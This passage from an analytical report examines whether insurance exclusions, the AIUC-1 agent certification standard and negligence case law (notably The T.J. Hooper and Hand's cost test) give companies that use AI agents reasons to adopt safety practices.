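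The actual forms were often worse than this. One study of 44 forms found that insurers collected "only very rudimentary information" about customers' technical systems, and another found that many forms left out whole sections of well-known security standards. Larger customers sometimes skipped the form and answered questions in a meeting or by phone. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. If that company used agents, the insurer might not know which model provider they relied on.

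Insurers were better at helping customers respond to a computer break-in than at preventing one. They gave customers quick access to lawyers and technical experts, and all nine underwriters thought these services reduced losses. An insurer can see what a faster response saves on a claim, but it can't easily see an attack that a precaution prevented. These experts may have a conflict of interest, because the insurer may have chosen them and wants a smaller claim.

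### What changed after ransomware

Ransomware attackers lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. A surge in these attacks made insurers' prices swing abruptly in 2020 and 2021. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that brokers and applicants had looked for the lowest price and the weakest requirements, until the losses from these attacks allowed insurers that understood security to insist on it.

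Multi-factor login has since become one of the minimum precautions that insurers agree on, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2021, large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to combine and analyse their data for members. The agreed minimum supports the second premise, since buyers that needed cover now had a commercial reason to adopt a particular precaution. But insurers made an established precaution harder to avoid only after losses had become severe. They did not invent it or learn it from a few leading customers. The pressure to adopt it could ease again when insurance is plentiful and insurers are competing for customers.

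It is much less certain whether insured companies became safer. Insurers that turn away careless applicants will have safer customers on average even if no company changes anything. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without insurance, or follow the same companies before and after an insurer introduced a requirement. The studies that Woods and Moore reviewed made neither comparison, and they covered the period before the ransomware surge. Not everyone has since accepted that insurance has a large effect. Decker's *Market Incentives*, a case study from the Stimson Center think tank, still lists insurance among the "relatively untapped incentives" for better cybersecurity.

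### Nuclear insurers and pooled data

Nuclear power is a stronger example for defenders of insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, US plant operators realised after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 that an accident could leave them with large losses that no insurer would cover. The operators formed an institute to set standards, backed by a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The institute accredits operators, has staff from other plants inspect each plant and pools incident reports. Plants that do well pay lower premiums.

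Serious incidents then fell sharply. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so the inspections may not have caused the whole decline. Still, each operator had an unusually good reason to inspect the others carefully, because it would help pay for their accidents.

Nuclear insurers also judged risk well with little data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years that a reactor ran, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate works out to an incident every four years, compared with every 200 years under the government's. A later study found that the insurers' figure was roughly right.

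Pooling data seems to have helped in medicine too. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied confidential claims to learn what went wrong during operations. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums, a much larger discount than the Lloyd's underwriters described. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate among patients fell about tenfold, to roughly one in 100,000, although anaesthetic drugs and equipment were also improving.

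These examples only partly resolve the sceptics' doubts. They show that insurers and their customers can find out what causes losses and act on it, but they don't separate the effect of insurance from that of other changes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to take a larger role in AI, which would benefit the lead author's employer.

### When insurers have the most effect

The electrical and nuclear cases share some conditions that cyber insurance mostly lacked before 2020.

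| Condition | Electrical products | Nuclear power | Cyber insurance before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Wiring changes slowly | Plants run for decades | Software and attacks change constantly |
| Loss data | Insurers' surveys and national fire records | Shared incident reports | Separate records in inconsistent formats |
| Inspection | Laboratory tests and factory visits | Visits by staff from other plants | Mostly forms and conversations |
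| Author of the standard | UL, sometimes from a manufacturers' draft | An institute the operators formed | No common standard among insurers |

Stability in a technology matters because tests for it take time to write. The arc-fault interrupter went from the first study to a requirement in force in about seven years, while household wiring hardly changed. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. They see the short cycle as an advantage because insurers can learn faster. But if a standard for agents took seven years, agents would go through about ten cycles before it took effect.

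Inspection can make up for some missing data. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to study, but inspectors could examine how people ran a plant before anything went wrong. Cyber insurers had far more claims but struggled to learn from them, partly because they often didn't know which precautions customers had actually taken.

It also helps if someone other than the insured customer writes the standard, because a company that writes its own rules can leave out the expensive ones, but this hasn't always been necessary. Nuclear operators and anaesthetists helped write the rules for their own work, and both had reasons to make them effective, because operators shared the cost of one another's accidents and doctors paid high premiums when patients were harmed. If insurers adopt model providers' safety advice as their standard for agents, the providers have a weaker incentive than these groups did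 to make it effective, because their contracts leave most of the losses with other companies.

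## What insurers require of companies that use AI agents

An insurer whose customers start using AI agents can leave its policies as they are, exclude losses that involve AI, or sell cover that explicitly includes AI and sets conditions for it. A company may have to adopt particular safety practices to get explicit cover. The other two options don't require this, and in late 2026 both are far more common.

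Much of the public information about this market comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Cristian Trout and colleagues. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which maintains the AIUC-1 standard and arranges insurance for agents that meet it. AIUC employs three of the authors according to a footnote, but four according to the author list, including two of the company's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. Others work for Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon, though only Trout necessarily agrees with the whole report. The report has a conflict of interest because AIUC gains if insurers decide that they need a standard for agents. Its recommendations therefore deserve more suspicion than its account of what policies now contain, which can partly be checked against other sources.

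### Silent cover

Suppose a hotel lets an AI agent manage its maintenance. The agent misreads an email and cancels a boiler inspection, and the boiler later scalds a guest. The hotel's liability policy covers injuries to guests and doesn't mention AI, so the insurer probably has to pay. This is silent cover. The hotel has paid nothing extra for the risk, and the insurer may not know the agent exists.

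Over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Many insurers don't know how large that exposure is because they don't ask customers about AI, so they can't reward customers for supervising their agents. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how wrong the underwriters are, but it does give them a reason to start asking customers about AI.

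A policy that does not mention AI does not guarantee payment either. In the opinion article *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, Phillips (2026) points out that vague wording leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue about cover after a loss.

About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they hadn't priced. They responded by excluding those losses and then selling separate cyber policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the pattern repeating faster with AI. Insurers worry that one fault can produce many claims. For instance, if an AI camera misjudges parts on a production line, thousands of defective units may reach customers before anyone notices.

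### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Insurers could add them to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel in an advertisement.

The broadest exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for all of these losses if they arise out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that two narrower forms are also available. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the advertising wrongs and similar personal injuries, and CG 35 08 removes cover for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

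The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Agents fit this definition because they run on language models. Lyons's camera might fit it too, since a verdict of "pass" is arguably a response, though few people would call the camera generative AI. Trout and colleagues object that the definition doesn't distinguish a chatbot that answers and waits from an agent that acts for hours. Some insurers have written their own definitions, which increasingly mention autonomous agents, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

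The words "arising out of" widen the exclusion further. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. In the hotel's case, the insurer might refuse even if a caretaker had also ignored a warning light on the boiler.

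Insurance brokers have criticised wording this broad. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh said it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a financial interest in wider cover, but Studer's point is hard to dispute when a company's staff use AI for part of almost everything they do. Courts will probably have to decide how closely a loss must be connected to AI for the exclusion to apply.

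CG 40 47 matters less for accidents that cause only financial loss. For example, a general liability policy might not have covered the PocketOS outage anyway. A company would more naturally claim for such a loss under a cyber policy or an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. Insurers have also filed AI exclusions for errors and omissions policies.

### How many policies exclude AI

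By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each asked state regulators to let them use the standard forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (CGL is commercial general liability). Trout and colleagues add that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own forms, and that US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms. Phillips counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed.

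The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an online marketplace for contractors' insurance. It found no filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force. That share is lower than the approval rate of over 80%, possibly because insurers were still waiting for a decision or a start date on the rest.

These figures count filings, not policies, despite the title of Rosanes's September article. One insurer filing one form in forty states could account for forty records. The standard forms are also optional, so an insurer with permission to use one may add it to every policy, to a few or to none. Phillips notes that some groups that filed have not used their exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to begin using them soon. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing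 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) warns that how widely they are used may not be clear until customers renew their policies.

Such an exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. A hotel whose agent needs a manager's approval to cancel an inspection loses the same cover as a hotel whose agent can cancel one alone. The exclusion might lead a company to use less AI, but it doesn't directly give the company a reason to choose one safeguard over another. It could do so indirectly if companies then looked for separate AI cover with conditions. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large German insurer, expects this to happen and calls it "repurchase demand".

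### Cover that names AI

Companies that lose cover under an exclusion may struggle to replace it. According to Rosanes, no admitted insurance product provided the missing cover in August 2026. Admitted products come from insurers that the state licenses and whose policies it supervises. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when the Insurance Services Office dealt with computer break-ins in its standard forms.

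A few specialist agencies and insurers sell affirmative insurance, which explicitly covers AI losses. Some add it to an existing policy, often with its own low limit. Others sell a separate policy for losses such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues describe this cover as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

The highest coverage limits are about $50 million, a figure AIUC advertises. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* treats it as the company's own claim, because AIUC described the insurers backing the coverage only as "the world's most trusted". Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage. They also cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

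An insurer could use the price of this cover to reward precautions. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that starts with the expected loss, which is the average cost of an incident multiplied by its probability per use and the number of uses. The insurer multiplies this by factors for the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once, then divides the result by one minus its profit margin.

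Suppose a hotel chain's agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and one in a million leads to a loss, with an average loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 1.2 for the industry and by 1.25 for the risk of simultaneous claims, and wants a 10% margin.

| Agent's safeguards | Safeguard factor | Expected loss after all factors | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
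| Ordinary | 1.0 | $150,000 | $166,667 |
| Good | 0.8 | $120,000 | $133,333 |

The chain would save $33,333 a year by adopting the better safeguards, plus any losses it avoided that the policy wouldn't have covered. But the insurer needs to know that incidents happen once in a million conversations and that the safeguards prevent a fifth of them, and there are few past claims to estimate either figure from. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of the agent instead.

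### Why the underlying model is often excluded

Even policies that cover AI often exclude losses caused by a failure of the model provider. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million because of an agent. The insurer should expect 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, it will receive between 4 and 16 claims in about 19 years out of 20, so it can plan for them.

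Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the danger is a 1% chance each year that an update breaks it for everyone. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year of a bad update, which could bankrupt it.

The risk is somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the market, but each offers several models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues say that most agent makers keep a backup with another provider. For now, insurers limit the risk by excluding failures of the provider's model from coverage and keeping policy limits low.

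The exclusion could remove much of the coverage a customer thought it was buying. Trout and colleagues include invented answers among the model failures that insurers might exclude, yet losses from invented answers are among the main ones that AI policies promise to cover. If the hotel's agent promises a guest a refund that doesn't exist, the model may have made it up, or the hotel may have given the agent an old price list. Without detailed logs, it is often impossible to know which. An insurer that uses this exclusion therefore has a good reason to require detailed logging, one of the leading firms' practices, so that it can tell which losses it must cover.

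An insurer whose policy excludes losses from model failures has less reason to demand anything of the model provider, because a better model would save it little. Providers already avoid most of these losses through liability caps in their contracts, so the exclusion removes another party that might have pressed them to improve.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to connect insurance with specific agent practices. Kvist compares it to SOC 2, the data protection report. AIUC-1's requirements, called controls, fall into six domains. The table describes them using *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to carry out audits. It also lists the closest practice among the leading AI firms.

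| Domain | What it covers | Closest practice at the leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls, safeguards against leaks | Limited access |
| Security | Simulated attacks, monitoring, defences against hidden instructions | Tests against malicious instructions |
| Safety | Outside tests, monitoring, human review of harmful outputs | Human approval, though this review comes after the output |
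| Reliability | Tests for invented answers and unauthorised tool calls | Limits on the agent's tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, failure plans, checks on suppliers | Accountability rules in company safety policies |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and threats to national security | Misuse safeguards in company safety policies |

A company that wants a certificate first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff compare the agent with the standard and help the company add what is missing. They then test the agent with realistic attacks, looking for problems such as leaked data and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months, and the audit takes place every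 year.

AIUC also revises the AIUC-1 standard every quarter. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while other descriptions mention more than 50, possibly because they refer to different versions. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will probably change about once every five years. Frequent revision helps AIUC-1 keep up with changes in agents, but two companies certified in the same year may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to check which version each company met.

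In an independent assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. A software company could certify a simple agent that answers questions and still sell a more powerful one that issues refunds. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business may be tempted to promise an easy audit. Zeltser thinks documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. But Mindgard, which sells tests of AI systems, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that the safety domain requires simulated attacks.

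Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear, and established insurers back its policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC would mainly risk its reputation and their continued support. That could still be a serious loss for a young company, but AIUC would already have collected its fees.

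### One requirement, from text to evidence

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. AIUC-1's control D001 calls for technical safeguards against answers like this, such as a groundedness filter, which compares the agent's answer with approved documents before the customer sees it, and citations that let the customer check the answer.

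Suppose an agent is about to tell a hotel guest that cancellation is free until noon on the day of arrival. The filter finds that the hotel's policy requires 48 hours' notice and blocks the answer. To prove it has such a filter, the company shows the auditor "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". Prediction Guard, which sells this kind of check, quotes that wording from the standard.

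The code proves that the filter exists, but not that it catches many errors. Control D002 therefore requires outside experts to test the agent for invented answers at least every three months. The control is mandatory for agents that produce text or speech, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. A report of the results serves as evidence, and the company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. Trout and colleagues say the agent must reach a set score to earn its certificate.

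The technical tests check whether the safeguard works, but AIUC runs them itself. AIUC is independent of the company that made the agent, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with insurance backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Kvist. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but it does not name the insurers or state the policy's limit.

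Thousands of tests can reveal common faults but provide little evidence about rare ones. Even if the agents had passed every test, and the tests had resembled ordinary conversations, the results would only have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than about one conversation in 1,950 goes wrong. For the hotel chain in the earlier example, with its 2 million conversations a year, that would allow up to about 1,000 failures a year, while its premium was based on two. AIUC also makes its tests deliberately hostile, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but makes it harder to estimate how often an agent fails with ordinary customers. An insurer would still need claims data or a good deal of judgement to set a price.

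ElevenLabs also says that agents its customers build on its platform already meet up to 75% of the standard's requirements, because the platform includes the necessary safeguards. One customer, whose agent answers questions about property, earned a certificate in four weeks, after ElevenLabs' engineers helped make the agent more resistant to attack.

This is some of the best evidence so far for the second premise, because a company changed its agent to meet a named standard. But ElevenLabs was advertising its own service, and it does not say whether the customer wanted insurance or a certificate to show buyers. ElevenLabs also says it built safeguards into its own products from the beginning, so the standard may have changed less at ElevenLabs.

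Few other certified companies are easy to identify. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) includes an AIUC-1 entry for the company, which makes sales coaching software. These two examples show that companies can meet the standard, but they are too few to show that meeting it is common practice.

### Four standards on invented answers

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and STAR for AI, a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The four differ sharply in how they deal with invented answers.

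| Standard | Requirement or advice on invented answers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards and a passing score in tests | Annual audit and quarterly tests |
| NIST framework | Names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | None, because the framework is voluntary guidance |
| STAR for AI | A general control on invalid outputs, with no specific safeguard | Audit |
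| ISO 42001 | Does not mention the risk, but requires the company to define and document how it tests its systems | Audit |

A company that makes booking agents for hotels might satisfy ISO 42001 with a written procedure in which an employee reads twenty conversations a month. An auditor could confirm that the employee read them even if the agent still invented a refund every day. AIUC-1 would require the company to install a safeguard and pass a test. But ISO 42001 is broader, so it can apply to many kinds of AI and won't need rewriting whenever someone invents a better filter.

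Zeltser agrees with Trout and colleagues that ISO 42001 is about how a company manages AI, not how its agents behave, and that no company can get a certificate against NIST's framework, so AIUC's employees did not make up this difference. But the example of invented answers favours AIUC-1, which has controls written for that risk and none for the cloud companies and model providers that an agent depends on. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme covers security across the AI supply chain, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) give advice on controls in 18 domains. A comparison based on the PocketOS accident might have favoured the Alliance, because the missing delay was at a cloud supplier.

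### Whose practices AIUC-1 contains

AIUC acknowledges mostly public bodies and nonprofits as sources for AIUC-1. If AIUC-1 spread the leading AI firms' practices, its controls should come from those firms' documents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists NIST's framework, the European Union's AI Act and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. Zeltser's assessment adds the list of the ten main risks in agent software from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

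The controls on invented answers are especially hard to trace to the leading firms. Those firms' shared advice on agents concentrates on permissions, isolation, approval and attacks, and does not require a filter that checks answers against approved documents. Invented answers are a greater worry for companies whose agents talk to customers, and for their insurers. AIUC-1 seems to have started from the losses that businesses fear, as fire insurers did with electrical wiring.

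AIUC nevertheless has close ties to the leading firms. Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first employee working on products and sales. Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. AIUC's first investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a former head of security at Google Cloud. Nat Friedman, who led the investment, used to run GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and later joined Meta's AI lab.

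John Bautista, a partner at the law firm Orrick, also contributed to the standard. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, HubSpot, Oracle and Databricks among the consortium's members. None of these is a leading model provider, and JP Morgan is better known as a buyer of software. HubSpot's Breeze agents were among the few in the AI Agent Index with no documented way to stop them.

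These ties show that people from the leading firms helped found and fund AIUC, but not that those firms dictated any control. Kvist has said that leaving safety to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't work, because companies have already retreated from voluntary commitments. The similarities in the table of six domains could come from Kvist's and Dattani's experience, from the public frameworks or from security engineers' shared training. The standard places no requirements on model providers, which suits Anthropic. Investors from the model providers could have influenced that omission, but a standard for companies that build and use agents might have left model providers out without any such investor, since those companies can't change the model.

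### Do insurers require agent practices at scale?

There is little evidence that insurers widely impose safety requirements on companies that use AI agents. Insurers that exclude AI require nothing, and those whose policies don't mention it often ask nothing. AIUC's policies come with detailed requirements, but only a few certified companies are publicly known. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask a long list of questions, such as how much human oversight an agent has and whether the company can return to an earlier version of it, which suggests that many underwriters don't ask them yet.

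Companies that seek a certificate may do so to satisfy buyers rather than to get insurance. Schellman says buyers increasingly include AI governance in their assessments of suppliers, and Zeltser thinks demand from buyers is the clearest reason for an agent maker to pursue AIUC-1. If so, the standard could spread as SOC 2 did, because buyers ask suppliers for it, and insurance would be a further reason to get certified.

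The exclusions may be an early stage, with insurers demanding more later. Insurers agreed on minimum precautions against computer break-ins only after ransomware had cost them large sums. No comparable wave of AI claims has arrived. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". With so few claims, insurers can't easily learn which precautions work, so they lack the evidence to insist on any. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body for financial regulation, for a common way to classify AI incidents and near misses, which would help insurers learn before losses become large.

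After a costly accident, an insurer could demand approval steps, narrow permissions and logs from every customer that uses agents. It would then have to write those conditions, decide how much they are worth and find a way to check them. An insurer that already has permission to use the CG 40 47 exclusion could instead add it when each customer renews, which would take much less work but leave the customers' agents unchanged.

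## How courts use industry practice to judge reasonable care

A company whose insurer has excluded AI losses must pay for its own defence if someone sues over an accident. It will probably argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors. American judges, who have heard similar arguments in cases about tugboats, shower doors and forklifts, usually let a jury hear evidence of industry practice but rarely treat it as decisive. Under the third premise, courts would go further and treat what the leading firms do as the measure of reasonable care.

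### Two tugs in a storm

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank off New Jersey after other vessels rescued their crews.

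The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio at ten every morning and evening. Four other tows had received the morning forecast, or something like it, and had taken shelter at the breakwater. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The tugs Hooper and Montrose missed both forecasts because their only radios belonged to the masters and did not work. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

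In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the owners of the coal sued the barge owner, and the barge owner sued the owner of the tugs. The trial judge, Coxe, tried all the claims together. He found the barges unseaworthy, and he found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. "Unseaworthy" here meant roughly "carelessly equipped".

The tugs' owner appealed and lost. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held that the owner could not escape liability just because the towing business had not generally adopted radios, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a useful device. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not manoeuvre easily once a storm had begun. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he thought courts, not trades, must decide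 what care the law requires.

Hand also had a narrower reason, which may matter more for agents. He found no settled custom, since one towing line supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews. When some members of a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". A leading firm's practice could therefore help show that other agent makers were careless, even if most of them had not yet adopted it.

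The barge owner recovered only half of its loss from the tugs, because its barges had leaked in weather they should have withstood and their pumps had failed. Courts could divide the blame for an AI agent's mistake in the same way, since several companies usually control the precautions against it.

### Did the trade really lag?

Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, disputed the facts behind this ruling. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) reports that both Epstein and the scholars William Landes and Richard Posner reviewed the case record and concluded that at least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case summary for law students, says the tug owner's own witness gave the 90% figure at trial and called a radio "necessary equipment". If that is right, most of the trade already had radios and the Hooper's owner had fallen behind, so a court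 that simply enforced custom could have reached the same result.

The two accounts may be compatible. The witness was counting tugs that carried a radio, while Hand was counting companies that supplied one and kept it working. Many of the radios probably belonged to the crew, as they did on the Hooper. The same confusion could arise with agents. If most programmers choose to run coding agents in a sandbox but few employers require it, a claimant could argue that sandboxes are customary, and an employer could reply that it is not customary to require them.

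Landes and Posner also objected to Hand's reasoning, arguing that if a radio saves a tug's customers much more than it costs, they should be willing to pay extra for a tug that has one, so tugs should already carry radios. As a judge in 1993, Posner limited this argument to harm that falls on a company's customers. Strangers can't take their business to a safer company, so custom doesn't protect them in this way. On this view, a court might give some weight to agent makers' usual practices if PocketOS complained about its lost database, but much less if a driver complained about a missing booking.

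Hemel gives a reason why a trade could neglect a worthwhile precaution even when its own customers suffer. Suppose accidents cost a tug owner 10 on average. A radio costs 7 and is equally likely to reduce this loss by 9 or by only 1. Its average benefit is 5, less than its price, so the owner doesn't buy it. A study costing 2 would reveal how well radios work. An owner who paid for the study would buy a radio only if the result was good, for an average total cost of 2 + ½(7 + 1) + ½(10) = 11. Doing nothing costs 10, so the owner skips the study and doesn't learn how well radios work.

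But the study would be worth 1 on average to every tug owner, so it would pay for itself in any trade with more than two tugs. Hemel argues that lawsuits help produce this knowledge because each side has a reason to pay for evidence and the court may publish its conclusion. A small agent maker is in the same position as the single tug owner, while Anthropic and OpenAI can spread the cost of a study over millions of users, so they are more likely to find out which precautions work.

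### Shower doors and doctors

Custom can also help a claimant. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 case in New York's highest court, a tenant sued his landlord after a glass shower door shattered and injured him. He presented evidence that shatterproof glass had become common in shower doors. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) cites the case for the rule that custom is powerful evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. A landlord can hardly claim that safer glass is unavailable or too expensive if many others have already installed it.

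Industry custom therefore hurts a company that ignored it more than it helps one that followed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A company that did follow them has some evidence in its favour, but the claimant can still argue, as in the tugboat case, that the whole industry was careless.

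Medicine is the main exception. A doctor usually meets the standard of care by doing what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, which other doctors explain to the court. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a doctor who follows an established minority approach also meets the standard when the profession is divided. But following custom doesn't always protect doctors. In a 1974 case from Washington State, the court held that eye doctors were negligent even though the profession did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The case appears in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later rulings that cite Hand.

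Choi thinks the medical rule may suit AI developers better than the ordinary one, because their methods change quickly and a single standard would be hard to apply to many kinds of company and product. Experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, which would make those practices more public, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. If courts took this approach, the third premise would be largely true. An agent maker could defend itself by showing that it had followed either Anthropic's approval practice or OpenAI's, even though the two differ.

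Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors need a licence and can lose it. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers don't belong to a licensed profession that regulates itself, which may make courts less willing to presume that what AI companies do is reasonable. They also argue that custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects long experience, and companies have had little time to gain experience with agents. Anthropic's move from asking users about every command to approving many automatically shows how quickly a practice can change.

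The ordinary rule therefore seems to fit agent makers better. Even under that rule, Choi does not think a developer would have to use the latest research until it was well established in practice.

### Hand's cost test

A court that won't simply follow custom needs another way to decide how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge. Under his test, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. That harm is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability.

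Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of wrongly deleting a database worth $2 million, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An approval step costing $5,000 a year would remove 80% of the risk, cutting the expected loss by $16,000. Omitting the step is careless by this test, even if no other agent maker uses one.

The answer can change if the facts are slightly different. The approval step costs $5,000 in every row of the table.

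| Situation | Expected yearly loss without the step | Saved by the step | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20,000 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Users approve most requests without reading them, so the step removes only 20% of the risk | $20,000 | $4,000 | No |
| A delay on deletions has already removed 90% of the risk | $2,000 | $1,600 | No |
| The chance of an accident is 0.2%, not 1% | $4,000 | $3,200 | No |

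Anthropic found that people pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them, so the second row is a real possibility. In the third row, a company does not follow the leading firms' advice on approval but is still careful, because it has found another way to prevent the loss. A court that treated the leading firms' practice as the standard would get this case wrong.

Hand's test also includes losses that companies can ignore. In the earlier example of a $2 million loss, liability caps meant that a provider would save only a few hundred dollars a year by halving the risk. A court applying the test would count the whole $2 million, though the caps could still limit what one company in the chain recovers from another.

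Its main weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers. A jury normally decides what was reasonable, and few claimants could prove that an agent had a 1% chance of deleting a database. The best evidence may be in the agent maker's logs and test results. When nobody can estimate the risk well, a jury may instead ask what other companies do. So the leading firms' practice could matter most when there is little evidence about whether it works.

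A careful company can still cause other people losses. With the approval step in place, the agent in the original example would still cause an expected loss of $4,000 a year, and negligence law would not make its maker pay. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties.

### What 107 cases suggest

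Hurwitz and Lu examined how courts have used industry standards, which ranged from formal engineering documents to companies' own policies. They searched a legal database for terms such as "industry standard" close to "liability", read the results and kept 107 cases in which the standard was relevant to the court's decision. The cases involve products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. The sample is not comprehensive and leaves out disputes that settled, and Hurwitz and Lu consider it too small for detailed statistical work.

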